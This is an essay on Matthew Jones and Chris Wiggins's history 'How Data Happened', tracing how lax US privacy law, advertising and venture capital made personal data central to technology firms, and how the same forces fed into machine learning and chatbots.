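# Matthew L. Jones and Chris Wiggins on advertising, venture capital and corporate power over data

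## The authors, their book and the privacy law of 1974

*How Data Happened*, by the historian of science Matthew L. Jones and the applied mathematician Chris Wiggins, is a history of data and its uses from the statisticians of the late eighteenth century to machine learning. W. W. Norton published it in March 2023. The later chapters examine how personal data became the core business of the largest technology firms. Jones and Wiggins argue that this resulted from decisions that could have gone another way, and that the technology did not require it. American law left companies largely free to collect records about people, advertisers paid for increasingly detailed knowledge of their customers, and investors put money into firms that promised to grow fast.

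Jones studied at Harvard and Cambridge and taught at Columbia University from 2000 until 2023, when he moved to Princeton. His early work was on the mathematics of several centuries ago. Bordonaro (2026) reports in *Matthew Jones Studies the History of Data, Surveillance, and AI*, a profile for Princeton Alumni Weekly, that Jones is now working on books about how the United States came to monitor its residents' communications. Wiggins is an associate professor of applied mathematics at Columbia. He was also chief data scientist of The New York Times from 2013 to 2026, then moved to CNN to lead its work on machine learning and AI. His work at the Times is relevant because the two authors point to the paper's subscriptions as an alternative to surveillance advertising, which is chosen for each person from records of what that person does.

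### The course and the book

The book grew out of an undergraduate course, "Data: Past, Present, and Future", which Wiggins and Jones first taught at Columbia in early 2017. The course combined history with applied mathematics, which was so rare that the university needed a new four-letter code to list it, according to Columbia News' *Collaboratory@Columbia to Embed Data Literacy Throughout Curriculum* (2017). In a session on polls and social media that February, Wiggins told the students to ask who was producing a survey, who was funding it and what they wanted. The original proposal, Columbia University's *Data: Past, Present, and Future*, set no prerequisites and admitted first-year students. Its stated aim was to make students "critical and effective participants" in a civilisation that relies on data.

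Jones taught the course with Wiggins for seven years. According to a Columbia University listing that names Wiggins and a different colleague as teachers, the course runs from the birth of statistics through eugenics and wartime codebreaking to "surveillance capitalism". The scholar Shoshana Zuboff uses that term for an economy in which firms profit by using personal data to predict and shape behaviour. Students read historical sources and run the algorithms in Python. The teachers introduce each technique together with the political and economic powers that encouraged it and gained from it.

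Most of the book's thirteen chapters correspond to particular lectures, the writer Ben Tarnoff notes in *How Everything Became Data* (2023), a review for The Nation. The book has three parts, and Wiggins explained the difference between the first two in *A History of Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023) for the site Tech Policy Press. In the first part, data gives power because people use it to argue about what is true. In the second, which starts with the codebreakers of the Second World War, data has become a technology that institutions run at scale, and holding it is a power in itself.

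Chapter 12 is called "Persuasion, Ads, and Venture Capital". (Venture capital is money invested in young firms in exchange for shares, in the hope that a few successes will cover the losses on the many that fail.) It comes between a chapter on data ethics and a closing chapter on power, and the order matters to the argument. Scientists who use federal money to experiment on people must submit their plans for review under published principles. Jones told Hendrix that in companies, neither the principles nor the means of enforcing them are clear. Chapter 12 covers what steered the companies, largely money from advertisers and investors, and chapter 13 covers who might steer them differently.

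### Contingency and the three powers

In the book, Wiggins and Jones use "data" as shorthand for all the data-driven systems that make or inform decisions about people, including the work of gathering and sorting records and the mathematics used to reach decisions from them. Credit scoring, for example, involves a file of past payments, a statistical model and a lender's decision. A history of the file alone would leave out the decision to grant or refuse the loan.

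At each step in this history, Jones and Wiggins ask who paid for a new capability and who could do more because of it. One example is their account of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service founded in 1952. By 1955, according to figures Tarnoff quotes from the book, more than two thousand listening positions were producing thirty-seven tons of intercepted communications a month. No existing machine could store or process so much, so the agency paid technology companies to build new storage. Businesses took up computing in the 1960s, and within a decade they held databases on millions of Americans, with records of credit card purchases, flights and car rentals. Public spending on espionage had helped give private firms a new kind of knowledge about their customers.

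Jones and Wiggins are also committed to contingency, the historian's claim that an outcome depended on choices and circumstances and was not inevitable. Jones summarized the idea on a podcast, Future Hindsight's *People Power and AI* (2023), as "it ain't necessarily so". He said that studying the history of a technology means seeing how things could have been otherwise, and his first example was the 1970s decision to leave corporate data outside strict privacy law. He told Hendrix the same year that there is "nothing eternal about lax privacy laws".

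Jones still held this view in March 2026, when he told Bordonaro that societies build systems so imposing "that we think things can't be otherwise", and that history helps people see that they could be. He rejected the common argument that new technology requires specific changes in the legal balance between privacy and security, saying that the internet and generative AI "don't produce that law". On the podcast three years earlier, he had agreed that technology moves faster than legislation but denied that it dictates what the legislation should contain.

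Contingency in this sense involves two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that a different decision was realistically possible at some moment in the past, which a historian can test against bills, hearings and votes. The second is that people can remake the arrangement because people made it, and this claim makes the book what Jones and Wiggins call an "actionable history". The second claim does not follow from the first alone, since a choice that was open in 1974 may have become very hard to reverse. Wiggins conceded on Future Hindsight that an economy organised around a few firms that depend on advertising will take a long time to dismantle, though he thinks that social norms can shift quickly.

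The book divides power into three kinds to describe who does the choosing. State power is governments' ability to make and enforce rules. Wiggins adds that governments also create the conditions in which companies compete. Corporate power is what companies can do to the people whose data they hold and to one another, as when one firm shuts another out of its platform. People power is individuals' influence as employees, who can walk out or leak documents, and as users, who supply companies with data and sometimes money. Legal scholars call this last kind "private ordering", but Wiggins told Hendrix that he prefers the plainer name.

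He described the relation among them as an "unstable three-player game". No player wins for good, and the contest may never settle. The players also form alliances. Jones spoke on the podcast of civil rights leaders who had joined with certain companies, despite sharing few of their values, to check government power and other companies. Wiggins insists on all three players because people who wait for the state alone, or for companies to restrain each other, give up the remedies that the other players could supply.

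The categories overlap. A voter belongs to the people but acts through the state, and an employee who refuses to build a product is part of the company she resists. Nobody can use the scheme to forecast which power will prevail, and Wiggins told Hendrix that it was far too early to predict the ending. The scheme is more useful as a list of places to look for explaining why a rule came out as it did. The Privacy Act of 1974 is the authors' main example of a rule that came out badly.

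### The Privacy Act of 1974

Americans began to argue about computers and privacy a decade before the law passed. In the mid-1960s the Social Science Research Council proposed a central store of federal statistics, and in 1965 President Lyndon Johnson put forward a National Data Bank as part of his Great Society programme. Congress held four hearings on the dangers in 1966 and 1967. According to *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022), speakers at the hearings saw the state as the main threat. Public outcry stopped the plan.

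Wiggins similarly told Hendrix that people in the 1970s worried about the state having all the data and "weren't concerned about companies". This is too simple, and it fits poorly with the book's own account of 1974. In the paper *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law*, Ozer (2025) draws on archives and oral history and finds that the debate included critics of business from early on. At a symposium in 1968, John Pemberton, the executive director of the American Civil Liberties Union, called for regulation of private as well as government data gathering, and Arthur Miller wanted limits on the information that private agencies could collect. Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina chaired eleven hearings on federal data banks in 1971 and remarked on public concern about "government and private records on individuals". In 1972 Californians added to their state constitution a right to privacy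 that applies to both businesses and government.

Ervin, who had also chaired the Senate's Watergate committee, introduced his bill in 1974. In a passage that Tarnoff quotes, Wiggins and Jones write that the bill aimed to make control of personal data "a right of every American citizen". It covered company databases as well as government ones. Besides secrecy, members of Congress discussed what automatic decisions might do to people and whether they would harm groups with little power the most.

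The bill had support in both parties, but business opposed it. One credit card company warned that if the law impeded the free flow of information, industry and consumers would both pay for the resulting inefficiency. According to the book, Congress cut the bill down under this pressure. The Privacy Act, passed at the end of 1974, bound only the federal government. It required agencies to publish descriptions of the records they keep, and it restricted them from sharing a person's data, even with one another, without that person's consent. The act was based on a "code of fair information practice" with five principles, which Zang (2024), in *The Privacy Act of 1974*, lists as openness, individual access, limits on collection, limits on use and disclosure, and information management.

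History News Network's *America's Privacy Policy* attributes the retreat less to lobbying than to the legislators' own free-market convictions. Advocates of the law stressed in committee that it would leave the private sector alone. Some senators thought a government commission that inspected companies' files would be as bad as COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret campaign against political activists. Both explanations can be true, but they have different implications for how close Congress came to regulating companies. It came close if a few industries frightened it out of a law it wanted. But if many of the law's own supporters thought federal inspection of private files was dangerous in itself, regulating companies would have required a change in political outlook as well as more courage from legislators.

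Still, there is good evidence that people at the time did not regard the matter as closed. The Act took effect on 27 September 1975. That December, *The Debate on Information Privacy* (1975), published in EDP Analyzer, a trade newsletter for data processing managers, reported that at least six states had passed their own privacy laws. It also reported that Congress was considering a further bill, H.R. 1984, which would extend privacy rules to state and local government and "all other types of organizations". A year after the supposed defeat, the editors, who had a professional interest in predicting correctly, still thought that rules for companies were coming and advised readers to expect them. But the decade ended without a comprehensive federal law.

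Wiggins and Jones are more interested in what followed the vote than in the vote itself. They write that after the failure to protect data outside government, its free use and abuse "came to seem a natural state of affairs". Companies built their practices on uses of data that the law had left unregulated. Later laws covered particular kinds of record, most notably the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, which restricts what healthcare companies may do with patient information. For other data, customers and legislators grew used to unlimited collection and forgot that Congress had once debated limiting it. On Future Hindsight, Jones said that the decisions of the 1970s are "frequently lost to time and seem immutable", and Wiggins observed that power over data moved from government to companies without equivalent checks. So when online firms looked for a way to pay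 for free services, advertisers could build on an existing belief that commercial data was not really private.

Later events both support and weaken the idea of a missed chance. Zang traces the principles of the 1974 Act abroad, where they shaped the first European data protection laws in the 1970s and later the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which does bind companies. The same ideas about the same machines produced wider protection under different politics, which makes the comparison something like an experiment. But Zang also shows that in the United States, Congress added exceptions to the Act and federal courts read the rest narrowly for decades. Ozer judges the law inadequate from the day it passed. An Act that covered companies in 1974 might have been weakened in the same way, so the authors' argument depends on such an Act being both passed and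 kept strong.

### Federal privacy law in 2026

The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Privacy Act covers federal agencies, and separate statutes cover fields such as credit reporting and health. Opponents of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency have invoked the Privacy Act in court to stop it from pooling agency records. The states have filled part of the gap. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) cites supporters of a federal bill who say that twenty-two states had privacy laws by June 2026.

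That bill, the SECURE Data Act, comes from House Republicans and would set one national standard for consumer data. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that the bill's backers present it as an American alternative to Europe's rules. The positions of 1974 have partly reversed. At the June hearing, the president of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce supported a federal law because small businesses struggle with rules that differ from state to state. Critics replied that the bill would weaken stronger state laws and favour large technology companies. According to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026), Hawaii's Office of Consumer Protection objected that the bill would cap protection and stop the state legislature from responding to new risks.

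The House has also passed a narrower bill on children's privacy and safety online, but key senators oppose it because they say it does too little to hold large technology companies accountable, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*. Quinlan (2026) reports in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that experts did not expect Congress to pass a general privacy law that year, given the midterm elections and its other priorities. For now, the states still set the rules for companies.

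## How advertising and venture capital made personal data the core business

American law left companies free to collect records about people, and Jones and Wiggins look to money to explain why companies wanted so many. In *Lecture 14*, his notes for a class on the subject, Wiggins (2018) listed the forces that limit ethics when industry uses data. The first was money, which included both investors and the business model. He then named users, who supply data, attention and content, and the governments and other bodies that make rules. Chapter 12 of *How Data Happened* is mostly about money. It begins with a cigarette campaign in the 1920s and ends with venture capital and technology companies' pursuit of growth.

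### Persuasion and attention

Wiggins and Jones start with Edward Bernays, an American publicist who made a profession of persuasion. In 1929 he worked for the American Tobacco Company, which wanted more women to smoke in public. He arranged for young women to light cigarettes during the Easter parade in New York and call them "torches of freedom". Newspapers covered the march as a gesture for women's equality, and readers did not learn that a tobacco company had paid for it.

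Bernays showed that a client could hire a specialist to change what people wanted, and that the specialist could work through news and social custom as well as paid advertisements. He did this without records about individuals, and he could not find out which readers later bought cigarettes. Smoking was already increasing among women before the parade, so nobody can say how much he added. Because the trade sold influence it could not measure, it had an obvious use for better data.

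The chapter then turns to Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, who wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Information uses up the time of the people who receive it, so their time becomes scarce as information becomes more plentiful. Simon advised organisations to build systems that took in more information than they put out, to save their staff time. A website funded by advertising has the opposite incentive, because it earns more the longer a visitor stays.

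Michael Goldhaber, a physicist by training, applied the idea to the internet in a 1997 essay, *The Attention Economy and the Net*. He argued that economies organise themselves around what is scarce, and that because online information is abundant and costs almost nothing to copy, the online economy would run on attention. Wiggins assigned the essay in 2017 and 2018 as the oldest piece he knew that captured how the attention economy works, meaning the market in which firms compete to win and sell people's limited attention. Goldhaber expected attention to displace money as the main form of wealth, but the firms that gathered attention sold it for money.

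Broadcasters had sold audiences to advertisers for decades while knowing little about any particular viewer. Wiggins's 2018 class watched *Television Delivers People*, a seven-minute 1973 video by Richard Serra and Carlota Fay Schoolman, which he considered the oldest statement of the idea that "you are the product". Scarce attention can explain why advertising came to the web, but it doesn't fully explain why companies kept files on individuals.

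### Why advertisers wanted records

Jones told Future Hindsight that in the early days of the internet it was not clear how anyone would pay for content or email. In his account, the eventual answer came about because people already had a sense that commercial data was not really private, and because advertisers moving from older media to the web pushed to understand their customers better. Unlike print and television, the web let advertisers count the clicks on an advertisement and sometimes follow a click through to a sale. A site's computers record each request for a page, and a cookie, a small file that the site stores in the visitor's browser, lets the site recognise the same browser later.

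A site can earn more from the same visitors by choosing its advertisements well. Suppose, as an illustration, that it earns $1 a click and 0.2% of the people who see an advertisement click on it. A thousand showings then bring in $2. If better-chosen advertisements raise the click rate to 0.5%, the same thousand showings bring in $5. The site can spend anything less than the extra $3 on data and computing and still come out ahead. At a billion showings a month, the monthly gain is $3 million before those expenses.

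The sum rises with the click rate. Records of what a person did last week may raise that rate, but so may matching the advertisement to the page they are viewing, so the click rate alone doesn't explain why advertisers prefer personal records. Wiggins suggested on the podcast that part of the reason was salesmanship. Companies that sell advertising space have to persuade marketers that the space is valuable, so they say that detailed data about people makes their algorithms valuable. He called this "one narrative" that has become "one economy". On this view, demand for data could grow even if the data improved advertising only a little, as long as marketers believed the pitch.

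Engineers also made decisions that favoured collection. Jones regards it as a turning point that web browsers came to require people to opt out of tracking. He said this seemingly trivial technical setting changed the browser's relationship to its user. In an earlier interview, Future Hindsight's *The Ethics of Big Data* (2019), he pointed out that technology developed in the 1990s would have made cash transactions largely anonymous. Small anonymous payments might have funded some of what advertising came to fund. Jones's example is evidence that engineers had an alternative, but it does not show that enough people would have paid.

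### Venture capital and growth before revenue

Advertising brings in substantial money only when a site has a large audience, so somebody has to cover the costs until then. In the American technology industry, that was usually a venture capital fund. These funds expect most of their investments to fail, which has consequences for the companies that survive.

Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of ten companies and wants to triple its money, to $30 million. If nine of the companies return nothing, the tenth must return all $30 million, or 30 times the fund's stake. To do that in ten years, it would have to grow in value by about 40% a year. Even if one of the other nine were a sound business that doubled the fund's money, the tenth would still have to return 28 times the fund's stake. Because the fund cannot predict which company will be the winner, it has reason to push all ten to try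 for enormous growth.

In *The Pilgrimage to Sand Hill Road*, Thompson (2022) examined venture funding for publishing-related start-ups. He found that most venture-funded start-ups do not succeed, and that they tend to develop very differently from many traditional businesses. The funding therefore affects what kind of company gets built as well as how fast.

Wiggins and Jones connect this with blitzscaling, the practice of putting rapid growth ahead of profit, which the investor Reid Hoffman promoted. They contrast it with the car, for which societies took decades to work out norms and rules. Venture-funded software can reach millions of people before legislators have formed a view of it. The book's cases include Uber and WeWork. Uber opened in city after city while officials were still arguing over whether taxi rules applied to it, and it used investors' money to keep fares low. It did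 not make an annual operating profit until 2023. WeWork took long leases on buildings and rented out desks for short periods. Its losses in 2018 exceeded its revenue, and it withdrew its planned stock market listing in 2019.

Uber and WeWork are good evidence that venture capital lets a company grow before it has a working business or a settled legal position, but much weaker evidence about personal data. Uber's passengers paid fares and WeWork's tenants paid rent, so neither company depended on surveillance advertising during its rapid growth. The chapter's argument holds only if venture capital favours advertising in particular, and there is a plausible reason why it would. A free service spreads faster than one with a price, and a company can add advertising after the users have arrived, which suits investors who want scale first and revenue later.

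Jones told Hendrix, in a conversation about the chapter, that it is no "truth of nature" that companies should be organised in a way that makes huge early spending plausible. He considers the arrangement a distinctive product of American corporate law. Legislators could therefore change technology companies' incentives without legislating on data.

### Engagement as the target

A company that has promised its investors growth needs a way to measure it. It picks a key performance indicator (KPI), a number that is supposed to track the company's aims, and often chooses some form of engagement. This can mean how many things people click or how many minutes they watch, Wiggins told Future Hindsight, and under the advertising model a rise in either directly increases profit.

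Growth teams, the engineers and analysts whose job is to raise such numbers, work largely by experiment. They show one version of a page to some users at random and another to the rest, keep the version with the higher figure, and then try another change. Thousands of small tests can reshape a product without anyone having decided what it should become. Ranking software does something similar for each user by predicting which item that person is most likely to click or watch and putting it at the top.

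Measuring how long an item holds people's attention doesn't require anyone to ask whether it is true or does the viewer any good. If a false story and an accurate one each hold a thousand people for five minutes, they score the same. In their book, Wiggins and Jones describe a precedent for this mistake in Victorian debates about poverty. Statisticians who could not measure poverty directly used "pauperism", an administrative category, as a stand-in, and people came to treat it as poverty itself. Minutes on a site may likewise begin as a rough sign that people like it, but once a team's success depends on those minutes, the team has reason to raise them whether people like the site or not.

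Jones and Wiggins argue that growth teams came to treat connecting more people as good in itself. Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president, put this view bluntly in a 2016 memo that BuzzFeed later published. He wrote that anything that connected more people more often was "de facto good", and acknowledged that someone might die in a terrorist attack coordinated with the company's tools. He later said he had not agreed with the memo even when he wrote it and had meant to provoke discussion. Even so, the memo suggests he thought the view was familiar enough at Facebook to be worth raising.

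Jeff Hammerbacher, who led Facebook's early data team, complained in 2011 that the best minds of his generation were working out how to make people click on ads. Jones told Hendrix that he and Wiggins used the remark, which echoes Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, because it captured the gap between what the new data techniques could do and the narrow uses companies and governments were finding for them.

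### Microtargeting for any buyer

Platforms then sold access to what they had learned about their users. Microtargeting, which means showing different messages to small groups picked out by their data, had once required a large database and people who could analyse it. Facebook's lookalike audiences removed much of that requirement. An advertiser uploads a list of existing customers, and Facebook matches the names to accounts. Its software looks for what those accounts have in common and finds other users who resemble them. The advertiser can then pay to reach, say, the 1% of users in a country who are the closest match. In a country with 100 million users, a list of a few thousand customers would produce an audience of a million people. The advertiser needs no statistical skill and never learns who those people are.

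Wiggins uses the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's term "persuasion architectures" for such systems, in which an algorithm and a product's design together make influence more effective. He said on Future Hindsight that advertising, news and political persuasion have all become examples. A campaign can upload a list of supporters as easily as a shoe shop can a list of customers. Wiggins and Jones argue that the tools moved from commerce into politics faster than norms or laws could adjust.

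Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, is the best-known case. According to The MIT Press Reader's *How Data-Fueled Neurotargeting Could Kill Democracy*, the firm sent tailored political messages to people who had answered its surveys on Facebook and to millions of "lookalike" users. Wiggins and Jones write that there is no consensus on the ultimate effects of such campaigns. But they argue that a platform that sells microtargeting to any buyer has changed who can attempt mass persuasion, even if many of the attempts fail.

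### Google made money before it built profiles

Google is the hardest case for the venture capital part of this argument. Sergey Brin and Larry Page founded the company in 1998, and in June 1999 the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins invested $25 million in it. Google then had a popular free search engine and hardly any income. Technology shares began to collapse in the spring of 2000, and that October Google introduced AdWords, which sold text advertisements beside search results. In *The Legacy of the Dot-com Era*, a chapter of his history of surveillance advertising, Crain (2021) attributes the decision to earn money from advertising to Google's founders and financiers together. So far events fit the book's account well, because investors paid for a free service while it grew and advertising came afterwards.

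Google soon became profitable. Its 2004 prospectus reported a loss on revenue of $19 million in 2000, then a profit of $7 million on revenue of $86 million in 2001. The company did not sell shares to the public until August 2004, and its revenue that year was about $3.2 billion. According to Crain, it achieved this without building profiles of individuals for advertisers. It chose advertisements by the words in the search, so someone looking up Yellowstone National Park might see ads for nearby campsites. Advertisers bid against one another and paid only when somebody clicked.

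From 2002 Google ranked advertisements by both the bid and how often people clicked on them. Suppose, with invented figures, that advertisers pay their full bids. A $1 bid with a click rate of 0.5% brings in $5 per thousand showings, while a $2 bid with a rate of 0.2% brings in only $4, so the lower bid gets the better place. Google needed a great deal of data on how people in general responded to an advertisement, but it didn't need a file on the person searching.

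This company had venture capital, a free product and very fast growth, and it made money from advertising without needing personal profiles. Its example weakens any claim that this combination is enough to produce surveillance advertising. Search is unusual, though, because people type in what they want. Someone looking at friends' photographs gives an advertiser much less information, so a social network has a stronger reason to study its users' past behaviour.

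DoubleClick placed banner advertisements across a network of sites owned by other companies and used consumer data to choose which ones to show. It was a stock market favourite during the dot-com boom, but in the crash two-thirds of its clients went bankrupt or cut their advertising budgets. Even so, it delivered more targeted banners in each of 2001 and 2002 than in any year before the crash, and made its first profit. A private equity firm bought it in 2005 for $1.1 billion, about a tenth of its peak value. By then search advertising made up more than 40% of American web advertising and had overtaken targeted banners, which made up about 30%.

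In Crain's history, Google turned towards profiles because of the demand for further growth after its flotation. By 2004 search, which brought in nearly all of Google's revenue, had stopped gaining share of online advertising. One securities analyst called the company "a one-trick pony". Yahoo and Microsoft were moving into targeted advertising, and social networks were gathering personal details that a search engine could not easily obtain. In 2007 Google outbid Microsoft and Yahoo for DoubleClick, paying $3.1 billion, which included an estimated premium of $1 billion. It completed the purchase on 11 March 2008. Exactly a year later it announced "interest-based" advertising, which drew on the kinds of site a person had visited and was switched on for everyone by default. Susan Wojcicki, the executive in charge, said advertisers had been asking for it for a long time. Google's profits rose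 by half in 2009, to $6.5 billion, though advertising from profiles was only part of its business, which still included search.

Venture capital helps to explain why Google could offer free search and why the tools for surveillance advertising were available to buy, but not why a highly profitable company chose to use them. Google adopted profiles ten years after its venture investors put in their money and five years after the flotation gave them a way to sell their shares. The pressure in 2007 came from stock market shareholders, competitors and advertisers. Speculative money mattered less directly, by paying for the growth of DoubleClick, whose system and clients Google bought.

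### Facebook grew first and earned later

Facebook fits the argument much better. Mark Zuckerberg started it at Harvard in February 2004, and the venture firm Accel Partners invested $12.7 million the following year. The site carried some advertising from early on, but for years its managers put the number of users ahead of revenue. This led to losses of $138 million in 2007, on revenue of $153 million, and $56 million in 2008, according to the prospectus Facebook filed in 2012. Investors covered the losses, among them Microsoft, which paid $240 million in October 2007 for 1.6% of the company. That price valued Facebook at $15 billion, about a hundred times its revenue for the year. Investors were paying for the advertising Facebook might sell with a far larger audience rather than the advertising it was then selling.

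Facebook turned to advertising while it was still growing. In November 2007 it introduced an advertising system that included Beacon, which told users' friends what they had bought on other websites. Users protested and the company later shut Beacon down, but it kept its larger plan to sell advertisements using what it knew about people. In March 2008 it hired Sheryl Sandberg, who had built up Google's advertising sales, as chief operating officer. Revenue reached $777 million in 2009, when Facebook made its first annual profit, and $3.7 billion in 2011, 85% of it from advertising.

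Crain argues that social networks attracted marketers with information about people's interests and friendships that was otherwise difficult to get, rather than with any great technical advance in advertising. Facebook's funding, growth and personal data were parts of one business. Investors funded the years in which users filled in their profiles, and those profiles made the advertising worth buying. Facebook's success also put pressure on Google, so venture capital invested in one company helped change the behaviour of another that no longer needed such funding.

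Venture capital does not explain everything that followed. Facebook had been profitable for three years when it went public in May 2012, and public shareholders then wanted proof that it could earn more from each user. The company introduced lookalike audiences in March 2013, while its shares were still trading well below their initial offering price.

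## Power over information and machine learning, and how it might be limited

Facebook's software for finding lookalike audiences uses machine learning. A program works out from past records what makes two users alike, instead of following rules that someone wrote. It fits a formula to a collection of past cases, called a training set, and uses the formula to predict new ones. Wiggins told Future Hindsight that from 1955 until the mid-1990s most researchers in artificial intelligence thought learning from data was the wrong approach. He cited a 1983 essay in which Herbert Simon asked why anyone should make a machine learn when programmers could give it what experts already knew. The approach that relied on abundant data won, and companies that sold advertising had a lot of data on how people behave.

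### From advertising records to machine learning

Jones said on the same podcast that people create much of this data when they sort web pages into categories or choose their next word, and that their activity becomes "grist for the mill". An advertising platform gathers such data as a by-product. Each time it shows an advertisement, it records the case and whether the person clicked, so it doesn't have to pay anyone to label the result.

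Advertising also paid for the computers. Suppose better predictions would raise a company's advertising revenue by 1%. For a site that earns $10 million a year, the gain is $100,000, which might not cover one experienced engineer. For a company that earns $100 billion, it is $1 billion, enough to employ thousands. The research costs both companies about the same, so only the larger one can justify it. Better predictions then attract more users and advertisers, who leave more records. In Wiggins and Jones's account, the stores of data, the money for computing and the habit of optimising one number reinforced each other.

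Companies used the same money to hire people. Hammerbacher's complaint about clever people working on ad clicks carries more weight because he and DJ Patil are credited with coining the job title "data scientist". Wiggins and Jones write in the book that "of all the things to optimize, a generation had chosen manipulating attention". Jones told Hendrix that he heard "deep existential angst" in Hammerbacher's remark.

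The new techniques also had uses outside advertising. The book itself credits data science with advances in speech recognition, finance and biology. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its main rivals. Advertising had paid for this research, and because Google published it, companies without an advertising business could use it too.

### The Netflix Prize

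Researchers also needed an agreed way to compare methods, and the book's example is the Netflix Prize. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, released 100 million film ratings from about 500,000 customers. It held back 3 million more and offered $1 million to anyone who could predict them 10% better than its own software, Cinematch. In *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, the sociologist Matthew Salganik explains that this design made solutions easier to check than to produce, so Netflix could open the problem to everyone.

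Netflix scored entries by root mean squared error. It squared the gap between each predicted rating and the true one, averaged the squares and took the square root. If a program misses three ratings by 0, 1 and 2 stars, the squares are 0, 1 and 4, their average is about 1.67 and the score is about 1.29. A lower score is better. Cinematch scored 0.9525, which put the target at about 0.857. Several thousand entries arrived from more than 100 countries, according to INFORMS's *The sport of data science* (2012). After three years, Netflix announced the winner, a team that had blended hundreds of models to reach 0.8567. Another team matched that score but submitted twenty minutes later.

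Contestants in the Netflix Prize gained nothing by explaining why anyone liked a film. Wiggins and Jones see the contest as a symbol of a wider culture in which a community picks one score and competes to improve it, and they connect it with companies' use of key performance indicators (KPIs). Whoever picks the score decides what matters, and the engineers who compete on it don't have to consider that question.

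The prize is better evidence for this culture than for its connection with advertising, because Netflix made its money from subscriptions. The book also describes earlier handwriting-recognition contests run by a government standards agency, so advertising companies were putting more money and data into an existing practice. The best score did not necessarily make the best product. Netflix's engineers said in 2012 that they had never used the full winning blend of models because the extra accuracy did not justify the work. Two computer scientists also identified some customers in the contest's supposedly anonymous data by comparing it with public film reviews, and in 2010 Netflix cancelled a planned sequel after a lawsuit and questions from regulators.

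### Jones on what made ChatGPT possible

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jones told Hendrix that three conditions had made it possible. The first was a lax approach to privacy, together with free use of whatever was available on the web. The second was a form of corporate finance that made the enormous cost of building such a system plausible. The third was a large amount of "largely underpaid labor" alongside the highly paid programmers. He said all three came from particular laws and ways of organising companies, and could have been different.

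The first condition differs from the one that built the advertising business, because language models learn mainly from text. OpenAI, which had no search engine, social network or store of advertising clicks, trained ChatGPT's predecessors on web pages and books. This free material was other people's writing, and its owners have since contested the terms of its use. The New York Times, where Wiggins was then chief data scientist, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, although the judge had held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. Developers now pay some publishers for licences, but these came after the first systems had proved valuable.

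OpenAI's history is good evidence for the second condition. It began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and in 2019 created a company that could take investors' money, because donations would not cover the computing it wanted. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and far more in 2023. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) had made a similar point a month before Jones, writing that a decade of easy finance had let companies and venture capital funds put billions into an AI arms race. But Jones tied such finance to American corporate law and said of ChatGPT that "you can't imagine it without that". DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, later built competitive models without American venture capital, so the necessary funding does not have to be arranged through American corporate law.

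Two months before the interview, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could filter it out. Developers have since hired doctors, lawyers and programmers at much higher rates to write and check answers, so this work is no longer all poorly paid. Machine learning still depends on human labour, as Jones said.

### Who pays for AI, and advertising in chatbots

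The leading American AI developers get their money from different sources. In 2025 advertising supplied roughly three-quarters of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and nearly all of Meta's, and both companies used those earnings to spend heavily on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic sold subscriptions and access to their models, and investors covered the rest of their costs. Google is a major investor in Anthropic, so some of Anthropic's funding came from advertising even though it has no advertising business of its own.

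Chatbots began without advertisements, as Google and Facebook largely did. In February 2026 OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. The company said advertisers would not see conversations or influence answers. It matched advertisements to the subject of a conversation and, if the user allowed it, to past chats. Matching to the current subject resembles Google's early search advertising, while using past chats is surveillance advertising in the sense applied to social networks. Since December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising.

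OpenAI followed a sequence close to the one in chapter 12, with investors paying for growth and advertising arriving once the audience was huge. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users before the tests began. It also had millions of paying subscribers, which Facebook did not have at that stage, so advertising added to an existing income. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads* for NPR, expects the data that AI companies have been gathering to help aim future advertisements at very specific audiences. It is still unclear how much chatbot advertising will earn and whether it will change the answers people get.

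### Remedies under the three powers

In Chapter 13, Wiggins and Jones look for remedies in state, corporate and people power. Under state power, they discuss antitrust law and possible changes to Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Jones told Future Hindsight that much of the most important advocacy takes place in cities and states, for instance over facial recognition, although people think first of Congress or the European Union. He also wants parents and employees to question new software before their school or workplace adopts it.

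As an example of corporate power, Wiggins pointed to Apple's position since 2015 that privacy is a fundamental human right. In 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. On iPhones, this reversed the sort of default that Jones considers a turning point in the history of browsers. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. But Apple also profits from advertising. It receives a share of Google's search advertising revenue, about $20 billion in 2022, in return for making Google the default search engine on its devices.

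People power works partly from inside companies. Employees can walk out, leak documents, compare salaries or form unions, and skilled people can refuse to work for a company. Users can withhold their data. Wiggins and Jones describe the effect as "friction" in their book. Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse after thousands of employees protested in 2018, and then promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in 2025. The book also recounts how Google's ethical AI team fell apart amid firings and a dispute over research on the harms of language models. Wiggins said in 2023 that large technology companies were disbanding such teams. Workers have won concessions, but managers can withdraw any that aren't protected by law or contract.

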